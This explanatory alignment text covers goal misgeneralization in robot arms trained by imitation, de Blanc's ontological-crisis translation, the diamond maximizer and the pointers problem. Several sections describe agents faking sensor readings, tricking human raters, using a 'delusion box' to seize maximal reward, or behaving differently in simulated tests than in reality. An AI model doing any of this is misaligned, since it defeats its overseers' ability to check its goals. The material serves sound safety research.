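When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent stayed competent, which made its wrong goal easy to see. Failures of physical robots are usually harder to interpret. The walking robots and OpenAI's hand mostly fell, got stuck or dropped the block. Competent pursuit of the wrong target is easier to spot in robot arms that follow written instructions, because an observer can see which of several objects on a table the arm reaches for.

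### Vision-language-action policies

A *vision-language-action policy* is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and outputs arm movements. Engineers usually build one from a model that already handles pictures and text. OpenVLA, a widely used open policy, is built on a language model with 7 billion adjustable numbers. It divides the range of each number that describes a movement into 256 steps and represents each step with one of the 256 rarest entries in the model's vocabulary, so the network produces a movement much as it produces text. Another policy, π0, adds a smaller network that generates smooth movements directly.

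These policies learn mainly by imitation. A *demonstration* is a recording of the images, the instruction and the movements that a human operator or a planning program made. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded movements $a$ as probable as possible, given the images $o$ and the instruction $l$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(o,\,l,\,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, l)$$

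OpenVLA learned from more than 970,000 such recordings of several kinds of robot. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* that physical recordings are expensive. Many teams therefore add simulated ones.

This formula has no reward term, so the definition of goal misgeneralization that fits these policies is the one from Shah and colleagues, which does not require a reward.

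The policy receives its goal as an input, as the ANYmal robot did, but an instruction may be tied to the scene in a way that ANYmal's random commands were not. Suppose that in a set of demonstrations every scene comes with only one instruction. Then

$$p(a \mid o, l) = p(a \mid o)$$

and a policy that ignores the instruction can imitate the demonstrations just as well as one that follows it.

### Moving the salad dressing

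Most developers test their policies on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. They train on its demonstrations and test on the same tasks, with the objects in nearly the same places, and many policies succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspected that these scores mostly reflect memory. In *LIBERO-PRO*, they changed the tasks in various ways and tested OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, with 50 attempts per task.

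Success rates fell to zero in many tests with moved objects or modified tasks. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time the target was more than about 0.2 simulator length units from its usual place, and π0.5 failed every time it was more than about 0.4 units away. In one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts, while the other two never succeeded.

The researchers also watched the arm in the salad dressing task. When they moved the target bottle, the arm reached for the place where it used to be. When they removed the bottle, the arm went to the usual spot and closed its empty gripper. When they put a can of alphabet soup in its place, the arm picked up the soup. The arm made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. Zhou and colleagues describe these as recurring patterns but do not count how often each occurred.

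Three of these four tests cannot show goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition. The arm could not have done the intended task with the bottle gone or replaced by soup, and random letters specify no task. The demonstrations never showed an arm declining to act, so the policy repeated the familiar movement. The tests do show that the policy can run without the object or instruction meant to guide it.

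The moved bottle is a better test because the right action was available. An arm that goes smoothly to the bottle's old position might have the goal of getting its gripper there, or it might just be repeating a stored movement that ends there. Researchers could distinguish the two by starting the arm from various positions and checking whether it still reached the old place. Zhou and colleagues did not report such a test, so the evidence leaves the question open.

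### Seven kinds of change

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) did start the arm from different positions, but they measured only how often it succeeded. They tested ten policies, changing one aspect of the LIBERO tasks at a time. The table gives the success rates of three of these policies. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA with a second camera on the wrist.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
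|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera moved | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Arm starts in a different position | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Instruction reworded | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background textures | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Blurred or foggy images | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Extra objects, or target moved | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |

Most of these losses look like capability failures. In Fei and colleagues' examples, the arm misjudged where the object was after they moved the camera or the light cast new shadows. One arm hit an extra object because it didn't turn its wrist. In other examples, the arm mistook a nearby object for the plate, or went to the cookies when the reworded instruction asked for a dark-coloured dish. An arm that mistakes one thing for another may move skilfully, and its goal could still be the right one, as with the warehouse robot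 that had a faulty map.

When the arm started from slightly different positions, with the target in its usual place, π0 succeeded in only 6.6 per cent of attempts. This is evidence against the idea that π0 steers towards a remembered spot, because a policy with that goal should still have reached the target. A stored sequence of movements explains the result better, although the unfamiliar view of the arm may also have confused the policy.

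The arms still relied on their cameras and were not simply replaying recordings. When every camera image was replaced by black, success fell to nearly zero. When only the main camera was blacked out, policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of attempts, because they used its close-up view to guide the gripper.

Fei and colleagues then trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting, textures, wording, image noise and extra objects. In tests with a moved camera, its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. In tests with a different starting position, which the new demonstrations did not vary, it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. As with OpenAI's hand, the added variation helped most with the conditions that engineers had varied.

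Policies have since become much more robust. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded in 96.75 per cent of standard LIBERO attempts and, without further training, in 80.03 per cent of LIBERO-Plus attempts. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, and 96.2 per cent when the arm starts in a different position, the change that had made π0 fail. Moved cameras and large rearrangements of objects remained difficult. The best of the 2025 policies had scored about 70 per cent overall before the extra training, so the failures Zhou and colleagues found should not be taken as typical of current robots.

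These scores are weaker evidence about goals. In LIBERO-Plus, a reworded instruction still asks for the same task, so rewording doesn't lower the score of a policy that ignores instructions. Testing whether an arm follows its instruction requires asking for a different task. *RoboSeed* cautions that its results do not demonstrate an understanding of every change in wording.

### Asking for a different object

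Fei and colleagues did this too, first by deleting the instructions. In the group of tasks that differ in which object to pick up, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before, so the image alone must have been enough to identify the task. Its success rate dropped substantially only in the group of longer tasks.

Next they changed the instruction and the test of success but kept the scene the same. An arm that had learned to pick up the alphabet soup in one scene now had to pick up the tomato sauce in the same scene. The success rate fell almost to zero. In nearly all the attempts they illustrate, the arm completed the original task. For example, it put the soup in the basket when told to fetch the butter, and put the cream cheese in the basket when told to fetch the milk.

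This is the clearest case of goal misgeneralization in the simulated studies. The arm found, grasped and delivered the wrong object, even though its training had also included fetching butter in a different scene. The arm may have been unable to grasp butter in an unfamiliar position, as the tests with moved objects suggest. Shah and colleagues would ask whether a little further training would enable it to do so, but nobody tested this. Still, an arm that was only clumsy would probably reach for the butter and miss, and these arms didn't reach for it.

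The policies did respond to language in some tasks. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0 per cent of attempts in the object group but only 53.2 per cent in the group that LIBERO calls "Goal". Rewording could not have affected a policy that ignored the words. Zhou and colleagues likewise report that some policies were very sensitive to small changes in phrasing, even though they made the same movements when given random letters. The policies probably used the instruction where the training scenes did not determine the task, and relied on the scene elsewhere.

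### A physical arm and two bags

The examples so far were all in simulation, but Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) produced the same kind of mistake on a physical arm in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. *Shortcut learning* means relying on a feature that is irrelevant to the task but correlated with the right action in the training data. It is the imitation-learning counterpart of pursuing a proxy.

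The researchers put a bag of tissues and a bag of snacks on a table, with one camera on the left and another on the right. Every demonstration started with both bags on the table. In 20 demonstrations, all filmed from the left, an operator put the tissues on a plate. In another 20, all filmed from the right, the operator did the same with the snacks. After training π0 on these recordings, the researchers swapped the cameras, so the policy received, for example, the instruction about the snacks with the left-hand view. They ran ten trials for each condition.

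Human judges watched the videos and scored each trial 1 if the arm clearly went for the bag associated with the camera view, 0.5 if it hesitated or aimed between the bags, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded. Unlike a success rate alone, this scoring distinguishes going for the wrong bag from fumbling the grasp.

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate |
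|---|---|---|
| The 40 original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20 per cent |
| With a third object, filmed from both sides | 0 | 75 per cent |
| With artificial images of each scene from the other side | 0.15 | 55 per cent |

If the successful trials all scored 0, an average of 0.6 means the arm clearly went for the wrong bag in 40 to 60 per cent of trials. The judges did not record how often it then put that bag on the plate.

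This satisfies Shah and colleagues' definition well. The third object was a piece of paper, and the new demonstrations never showed the snacks from the left or the tissues from the right. After training on them, the policy still followed the instruction in both of those combinations, so it must have been close to capable of the task already. It had learned from the original data that the camera view determines the bag. The experiment is small, and the researchers built the link between camera and bag on purpose. The view was also not a simulator feature, since the demonstrations came from a real table. The result shows that a physical arm can competently go for the wrong object, but not how often ordinary robots do.

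Such links also arise by accident. Many policies train on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million recordings that different laboratories made separately. Each laboratory has its own robot, cameras and short list of tasks, so the look of the room can reveal the task. Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on this pool to put a spoon on a towel, in a simulator that imitates two of the laboratories' scenes. The spoon task comes from one laboratory's recordings, but all three policies consistently picked up a can of Coke, a task that occurs in the other laboratory's recordings but not the first's.

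To describe the problem, they measure how much an irrelevant feature $v$, such as the camera position, reveals about a relevant one $u$, such as the object. The measure $\bar{I}$ is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large collections that have no objects or camera positions in common, and in which the two features are unrelated within each collection,

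$$\bar{I}(u, v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of objects and of camera positions in both collections, in bits. With one object and one camera position in each, as with the two bags, $C$ is 0 and $\bar{I}$ is 1. With four equally common objects and four camera positions in each, $C$ is 8 and $\bar{I}$ falls to a third. The camera still reveals with certainty which collection a recording belongs to. It just reveals a smaller part of what the policy needs to know.

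Sharing objects or camera positions between collections can directly weaken the link between object and camera position. Xing and colleagues give a second formula, which sets an upper limit on $\bar{I}$ that falls to zero when both collections contain all the same objects and camera positions. This limit is wrong as stated because it ignores how often each object and position occurs. Suppose one collection has the tissues in 99 per cent of its recordings and the left camera in 99 per cent, and the other has each in only 1 per cent. The formula gives a limit of 0, but the actual value is 0.86. The limit holds only if the shared objects and positions are about equally common in both collections. A few unusual recordings may therefore help a robot arm as little as a few levels with a misplaced coin helped the game agents.

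Variety can even make things worse. In a simulated version of the experiment, the researchers increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. One policy's success with swapped positions fell to zero, because every camera position now identified a single task. They also found that, as the data improved, policies stopped going for the wrong place before they could do the right task.

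Xing and colleagues suggest why policies rely more on camera images than on instructions. The images differ greatly between laboratories, but the instructions are fairly similar. In a simple linear model, the first training step strengthens each feature in proportion to its covariance with the action. If one feature differs ten times as much between the two collections as another, it is initially strengthened about ten times as much. Real policies are not linear, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

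### Training on simulated and real demonstrations together

Instead of training entirely in simulation and hoping for transfer, many robot builders now use *co-training*, in which the policy learns from simulated and real demonstrations at the same time. The training program minimizes a weighted sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$$

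Real recordings are usually scarce, so the weight $\alpha$ keeps the simulated ones from drowning them out.

Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, trained a kitchen robot arm and a humanoid on simulated data together with real demonstrations, 50 per task for the arm and 20 for the humanoid. The simulated data included an existing collection of 72,000 kitchen demonstrations and a set of scenes built to loosely resemble the real tasks. Adding simulated data improved real-world performance by 38 per cent on average, even when the simulated scenes differed noticeably from the real ones.

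Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied a single task closely in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*. A robot arm with a cylindrical tip had to push a T-shaped block across a table to a target position, using images from two cameras. A person steered the real arm to produce demonstrations, and a planning program produced the simulated ones. Policies trained only on real data succeeded in 2 of 20 trials with 10 demonstrations, 10 of 20 with 50, and all 20 with 150. Adding simulated data raised the best results to 14 of 20 with 10 real demonstrations and 19 of 20 with 50.

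More simulated data helped up to a limit, which only more real data raised. Even a small share of real data was much better than none. To check these trends with more trials, the researchers used a second simulator, with different lighting and physics, in place of reality and tested each policy there 200 times.

### Policies that tell simulation from reality

*HyperSim* (2026) gives the common explanation that co-training works because the mixture encourages a policy to learn features that are the same in both domains. Wei and colleagues found that this explanation is at most partial. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to tell from a network's internal activity whether its input came from the simulator or the real robot. The probes showed that the best policies distinguished the two.

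In the simulator, the block moved only while the arm was pushing it. The real block behaved slightly differently, so the same situation could call for different movements in each domain. When the researchers made the simulated images match the other domain perfectly, performance fell, because the policy could no longer tell which physics applied and had to compromise between the two. Performance improved when they gave the policy a label saying which domain it was in.

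The two explanations are compatible because a policy can use the same features to find the block and the target in both domains and still push differently in each. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the policy did the intended task better because it adapted its movements, so the difference in pushing was neither goal misgeneralization nor capability failure.

A policy that can tell simulation from reality could also learn a different goal in each domain. Suppose the simulated demonstrations push the block to a spot 10 cm from the right one. The policy could learn the wrong target for the simulator and the right one for the real table, whereas a policy that cannot tell the domains apart has to imitate both targets from the same images. Wei and colleagues tested targets up to 10 cm off, along with other differences between the domains, and report that every kind of difference affected how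 useful the simulated data was. Their real-world success rates do not show whether a policy's targets differed between domains.

This complicates testing. If the warehouse engineers trained their robot on both kinds of data and then checked in the simulator whether it follows the painted rectangle or the loading bay, they would learn only what it does when its images look simulated. If the policy had learned to rely on the paint only in real halls, where the paint was always in the right place, the simulated test would not reveal this. The language-model agents in the security exercises pose a related problem because they had to judge for themselves whether a target was real.

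## Diamond maximizers and de Blanc's agents when the world model is replaced

Researchers had to infer the robot arms' goals from their behaviour, but theorists often study a simpler kind of agent, whose programmers write the goal down. This agent has a *world model*, an internal description of what its surroundings contain and how they change, and a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every state in that description. The agent chooses the actions that it predicts will lead to high numbers. Its *ontology* is the set of kinds of objects and states that the description uses.

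Even if the programmers write the utility function correctly, it may no longer fit when the agent learns that its model is wrong and adopts a better one. The function is defined over the old model's states, which the new model may lack or split into several. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The warehouse robot that aimed for coordinates had a milder version of this problem.

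Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, works this way and tries to maximize the numbers arriving on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about what the agent does to its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. He therefore looks for a systematic way to translate a utility function from one model to another.

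### De Blanc's translation procedure

De Blanc works with *finite state models*, whose states are hidden from the agent. At each step the agent sends out a motor symbol, such as "left", and the model moves to a new state and returns a sensor symbol. For each motor symbol $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, $A$, gives the probability of each sensor symbol in the new state. The agent's sensors and motors are the same in both models.

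Call the old model $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. The utility function $U$ gives a number to each state of $O_0$. De Blanc constructs a map $\phi$ that assigns to each new state a set of probabilities over the old ones. The utility of a new state $s$ is then the average

$$(U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U(s')$$

If a new state counts as 70 per cent an old state worth 1 and 30 per cent an old state worth 0, its utility is 0.7.

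The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, the map should match each state to its renamed counterpart, and if they are otherwise nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second one in the other direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. He then looks for the pair of maps that lets each model approximate the other as closely as possible.

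To predict the result of an action with the old model, one translates the current new state into old states with $\phi$, applies the old transition matrix, and translates the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts, and the same should hold with the two models exchanged. Both should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures the differences with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* $D$, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and adds them up:

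$$\sum_{x} D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi\big) + \sum_{x} D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}\big)$$

The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's verbal description because his printed formula multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes. In his example every action has a certain result, so the measure is easy to interpret. Each prediction gets a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the true result. The penalty is 0 when $p = 1$, about 0.69 when $p = 1/2$, and infinite when $p = 0$.

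In the example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utilities for the four cells, from left to right, are 0, 0, 0 and 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc searched for the maps with a hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that lower the total. It found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

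| New cell | What it counts as in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | Cell 1 (left end) |
| 2 | Cell 2 |
| 3 | 50.3 per cent cell 2, 49.6 per cent cell 3 |
| 4 | Cell 3 |
| 5 (right end) | Cell 4 (right end) |

The translated utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc thinks this matches intuition. He allows that the agent might also stand one step short of the end, though he considers this a bit of a stretch.

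The right end is an easy goal to translate because the agent's sensors distinguish it from the other cells in both models. If the goal had been old cell 2, the same map would give the five new cells utilities of 0, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The agent would prefer new cell 2, but it is much less obvious that the middle cell should be worth half as much.

The translation also loses information, because the old model's four states cannot distinguish all five of the new model's. After a translation to the old model and back, new cells 2 and 4 return to themselves with a probability of only 0.72, and the middle cell with a probability of 0.28. De Blanc's observation that the round trip nearly recovers the original state is therefore fair only for the end cells.

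De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or motors, when the models are continuous, and when their time steps have different lengths.

### Three cells become five

Time steps matter as soon as a simulator gets finer. Suppose a robot in a simulated three-cell corridor can push a box one cell left or right, and its sensors report whether the box is at the left end, the right end or neither. The goal is "box in cell 2", with utilities 0, 1 and 0 for the three cells. The engineers then replace the simulator with one that divides the same corridor into five cells, and a push now moves the box one of these smaller cells.

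De Blanc did not work out this case, but his definitions are enough to compare some possible translations. The table gives each translation's lowest total over all choices of $\phi^{-1}$, where a lower total means a better fit.

| How $\phi$ treats the new cells between the ends | Utilities of the five new cells | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Only cell 3 counts as old cell 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | Infinite |
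| Cells 2 and 4 each count half as old cell 2 and half as the nearest end | 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 13.7 |
| Cells 2, 3 and 4 all count as old cell 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 12.7 |
| Cell 3 counts 28 per cent as old cell 2, the rest shared equally between the two ends | 0, 1, 0.28, 1, 0 | 11.9 |
| Cell 3 counts 40 per cent as old cell 2 and 60 per cent as one of the ends | 0, 1, 0.40, 1, 0 | 11.6 |

The sensor readings partly determine the answer. New cell 2 produces the reading "neither end", as old cell 2 did, but the old end cells never did. A translation that treats new cell 2 purely as an end therefore rules out a reading that occurs, so its total is infinite. The same is true of new cell 4. The box must therefore have some value in each of the three inner cells, and in every translation in the table it has none at the ends.

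The procedure's two best-scoring translations both make cell 3, the exact middle, the worst of the three inner cells, although many people would probably call it the best counterpart of the old cell 2. In the old model, one push from cell 2 always took the box to an end. In the new corridor, a push towards the nearer wall still does this from cells 2 and 4, but from cell 3 either push leaves the box in another inner cell. A push away from an end in the old model also left the box in an inner cell, so the procedure treats the new middle partly as an end.

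Both of these translations are local optima, so a hill-climbing program could stop at either, and a more thorough search might find a lower total. A robot that used one of them would put the box in cell 2 or cell 4. This would be fine if the engineers had meant "clear of both walls" but wrong if they had meant "halfway along", and the old utility function was the same for both intentions.

The engineers could also count two small pushes as one old push. Cells 1, 3 and 5 would then behave exactly like the old three, and the middle would be the natural counterpart. But this conversion depends on knowing that the new cells are smaller, which neither model includes. If the corridor were instead longer, with cells of the old size, there would be no reason to double the pushes.

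### The diamond maximizer

The same question arises on a larger scale when a world model based on carbon atoms is replaced by one based on something more fundamental. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, discusses how to program an agent to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The article uses diamond because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. The article also gives the agent unlimited computing power, to remove other difficulties.

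Two obstacles remain. The programmers may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, and even if they do, they may not know how the agent's model represents it. AIXI is an extreme case of the second obstacle. It considers every program that could be producing its inputs and gives more weight to the ones that predict well. One of these programs may contain a detailed model of the world, but no general rule exists for finding the diamonds in it. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds does not help, because it could put such pictures in front of its camera.

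Arbital therefore considers a restricted agent, "AIXI-atomic", whose hypotheses are all simulations of a universe of classical atoms. Each atom has a type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to, so the utility function can count type-6 atoms bonded to four other type-6 atoms. But if this agent runs in the real universe, it will eventually see the results of nuclear and quantum experiments, which no simple arrangement of classical atoms explains.

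A person would probably conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding*. AIXI-atomic cannot take it, since all its hypotheses consist of classical atoms. The simplest one that fits the evidence is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside that computer, and according to Arbital it isn't obvious what it would do. AIXI-atomic would be wrong to conclude that its surroundings were a simulation, but an agent trained in game worlds could correctly conclude this.

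An agent that gives no probability to a universe of quarks behaves exactly like one that considers such a universe possible but does not care what happens in it. Both act only on the remote possibility that fundamental carbon atoms exist. Arbital uses this equivalence to explain why knowing today's physics would not be a full solution. Physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something more fundamental may underlie them.

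A practical agent would probably have trouble long before it discovered any new physics. It would think in terms of wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry, rather than model the aeroplane atom by atom. It might then find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and its utility function would have to be redefined to pick them out in the new representation.

Arbital states that nobody has a candidate formula for utility rebinding. De Blanc's procedure looks like one, at least for models small enough to write out as matrices, but it needs an old model that is roughly right and a new one that can be inspected. Even then, someone has to decide what matters in some cases. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds. The old atomic model did not distinguish the two, so a translation that preserves its chemical predictions would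 probably count both as carbon. Physics does not determine whether the designers want diamonds made of carbon-14. Arbital compares this question with whether a chimpanzee is a person, which becomes harder to answer once people think of minds as having parts.

In *implications of automated ontology identification*, an Alignment Forum discussion, a contributor poses a puzzle. Suppose a program could identify the right concepts from a few human answers to purely factual questions, even when the task required understanding human values. The information about values could not have come from the answers, so it must have come from elsewhere. One reply is that it came from the assumption that there is a true boundary to find.

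### Proposals for finding diamond again

One group of proposals limits the kinds of model the agent may use. "The thing that caused this picture" has no fixed meaning inside an arbitrary program, but it does in a *dynamic Bayesian network*, a model whose variables have explicit causes. The hope expressed on Arbital is that in a rich enough language of this kind, the best model of the real world would already contain diamond as a category. However, the network might represent the world only by simulating some other program, which would be as hard to read as an arbitrary program.

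The programmers would still have to find the category. They could describe its structure, for example by asking for things with four similar neighbours in a tetrahedral arrangement, and run the search again after every change of model. Or they could show the agent labelled pictures and make its goal refer to whatever caused them. Where several candidates fit, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers rather than pursue a mixture of all of them. But the agent then needs to recognize its programmers, and if its old definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, the same problem arises.

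*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed something similar for agents that learn their models from experience. The programmers write the utility function before the model exists, so they cannot refer to its states. Instead, they provide descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and the agent matches these to structures in the model it has learned. Hibbard admits that the descriptions may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching, and that the approach won't work in every environment. He expects it to work for agents designed to act in the physical world.

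De Blanc's solution carries utilities over from the old model's states to the new model's, so errors in the old model affect the result. Hibbard's keeps the descriptions, which the agent could match again to each new model, so the old model matters less. But the result depends heavily on how good the descriptions are, since a photograph of a diamond, for example, also fits a piece of cut glass.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) expects future systems to learn models more complicated than people's own mental models. This would make it hard to design safeguards into them, and hard for programmers to check whether a description had matched the right thing.

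Some critics think the diamond maximizer is a misleading example. In a comment under Arbital's article, one reader argues that the problem arises only from specifying a model of the world by hand and declaring which part of it is diamond. Nobody expects to build a real system that way. An agent that learns from experience what a word refers to could keep using the same learning mechanism after its model of physics changes, or its idea of the referent might shift along with its other beliefs.

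The objection seems right about hand-written utility functions, and none of the trained robots has one. It is less convincing about learning, because learning doesn't guarantee that the agent will attach a word to the right thing. Xing and colleagues' robot arm learned an instruction about snacks from demonstrations, but often reached for the tissues when the cameras changed places. The same commenter agrees that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a problem.

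### Goals about the world and goals about inputs

Hibbard's main purpose was to stop agents from deceiving themselves. Ring and Orseau had imagined a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent replace its own observations with any it likes. An agent whose reward is part of its observations could use the box to receive the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent assigns to the existence of such a box, and $r$ the average reward it would get by working normally. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $rP + (1 - P)$. The agent will therefore use the box if

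$$P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If normal work earns 0.8 on average, the agent must be at least 83 per cent sure that the box exists, and it can explore to become more certain. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

Hibbard's agent evaluates the world in two steps. From its history $h$ of actions and observations, it first picks the most probable model $q_0$, taking into account how well each model explains the history and how simple it is. It then averages the utility over the hidden states $z$ that the model considers possible:

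$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Suppose the goal is to have a box in a loading bay, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the box is there, so the utility is 0.9. If the agent tapes a photograph of a full bay over its camera, the camera will show a full bay, but the agent's history will also include the taping. A good model will attribute the new image to the photograph, so the probability that the box is in the bay will stay at 0.9. Hibbard therefore insists that the model must learn from the agent's actions as well as its observations. He supports his approach with two examples but does not prove that all such agents avoid delusion.

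Taylor et al. (2016) call goals of this kind *environmental goals*, as opposed to sensory ones. They ask how to train a system to put a sandwich in a room, using a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button whenever there is food. The system could produce the same readings with a paper picture of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight and a trick that gets the person to press the button, so the training data fits the fake sandwich as well as the real one.

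They suggest starting from one state $G$ in which there is certainly a sandwich, because a person has just put it there. The system summarizes each state $s$ with a short list of numbers $f(s)$, and the utility is higher the closer the summary is to that of $G$:

$$U(s) = -\lVert f(s) - f(G) \rVert$$

The summary should help predict future observations. A real sandwich and a paper one look the same now but will look different once the camera moves, so their summaries should differ.

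A delusion box defeats this version, because inside a good enough virtual reality all future observations are the same as they would be with a real sandwich. Taylor et al. therefore consider also requiring the summary to change only gradually. Just before the agent enters the virtual reality, it could still turn back and see that the room is empty, so the summary at that moment is far from the one for a real sandwich. If the summary can change only gradually, it must still be far from that one just after the agent enters. Taylor et al. say the idea needs more theoretical and experimental work.

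The proposal assumes that the set of states stays fixed. If the system replaced its model, somebody would have to put down another sandwich and see which state the new model assigns to the world. This would be easy for a sandwich but not for a goal that nobody can bring about beforehand.

Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a test problem that resembles leaving a simulator. An agent has to put an apricot on a plate, and its reward depends on hidden variables describing its surroundings. At first, the program restricts the agent's actions to a narrow range, such as 0 to 0.5, where it gets the reward only if there is an apricot on the plate. Later the range widens, and there are easier ways to get the reward without an apricot. The challenge is to train an agent that uses the wider range to produce more apricots.

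One approach looks for a statistical method that identifies the apricot as the hidden cause of the reward while the agent cannot yet interfere. The other widens the range several times, at first telling the agent whenever it has earned the reward in a fake way, and then no longer telling it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who comments in the article, thinks the second approach is easier to try but may only teach the agent not to tamper with the signal. He would have more confidence in an agent that had identified the cause if somebody else tampered with the signal. According to the article, nobody had tested the problem at the time of publication.

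### The pointers problem

In all of these proposals, the programmers know what they want but have difficulty describing it to the agent. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that the difficulty begins with human values themselves. These depend mostly on what statisticians call *latent variables*, things that people infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. People want the stranger to actually be happy; they don't just want to believe that the stranger is happy. But the happiness they have in mind is a variable in their own model of the world, and it may not correspond to anything in the world itself.

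Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

If an AI asks people to rank outcomes, they can judge only what it shows them. Someone comparing pictures from different possible worlds will rank a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but will not notice a genocide that the pictures miss. The AI may therefore learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Asking people to rank actions instead works only if they can predict the consequences and the actions make sense in their model of the world. Wentworth points out that genetic engineering might not have fitted the world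 model of premodern thinkers.

This leaves an AI with two bad options. If it uses the human's model, it will make the human's mistakes. If it uses its own, the things the human values may not exist in it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) separates the two components in a formula. A person's evaluation $G$ of a course of events $\xi$ is

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda(\xi)(\omega)\, R(\omega)$$

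where $\lambda(\xi)(\omega)$ is the extent to which a feature $\omega$ is present and $R(\omega)$ is how much the person likes it. If somebody values each delivered box at 1 and each broken one at −3, then two deliveries and one breakage come to −1. In these terms, the pointers problem concerns $\lambda$. An AI could know every value of $R$ exactly and still not know what counts as a broken box.

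### Natural latents

Wentworth does not think the problem is hopeless. The concept of a tree describes a pattern that occurs in many places, and even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. This observation underlies the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that a wide variety of minds in the same surroundings will come to use roughly the same concepts. If it holds, a goal that uses such a concept has a good chance of surviving a change of model.

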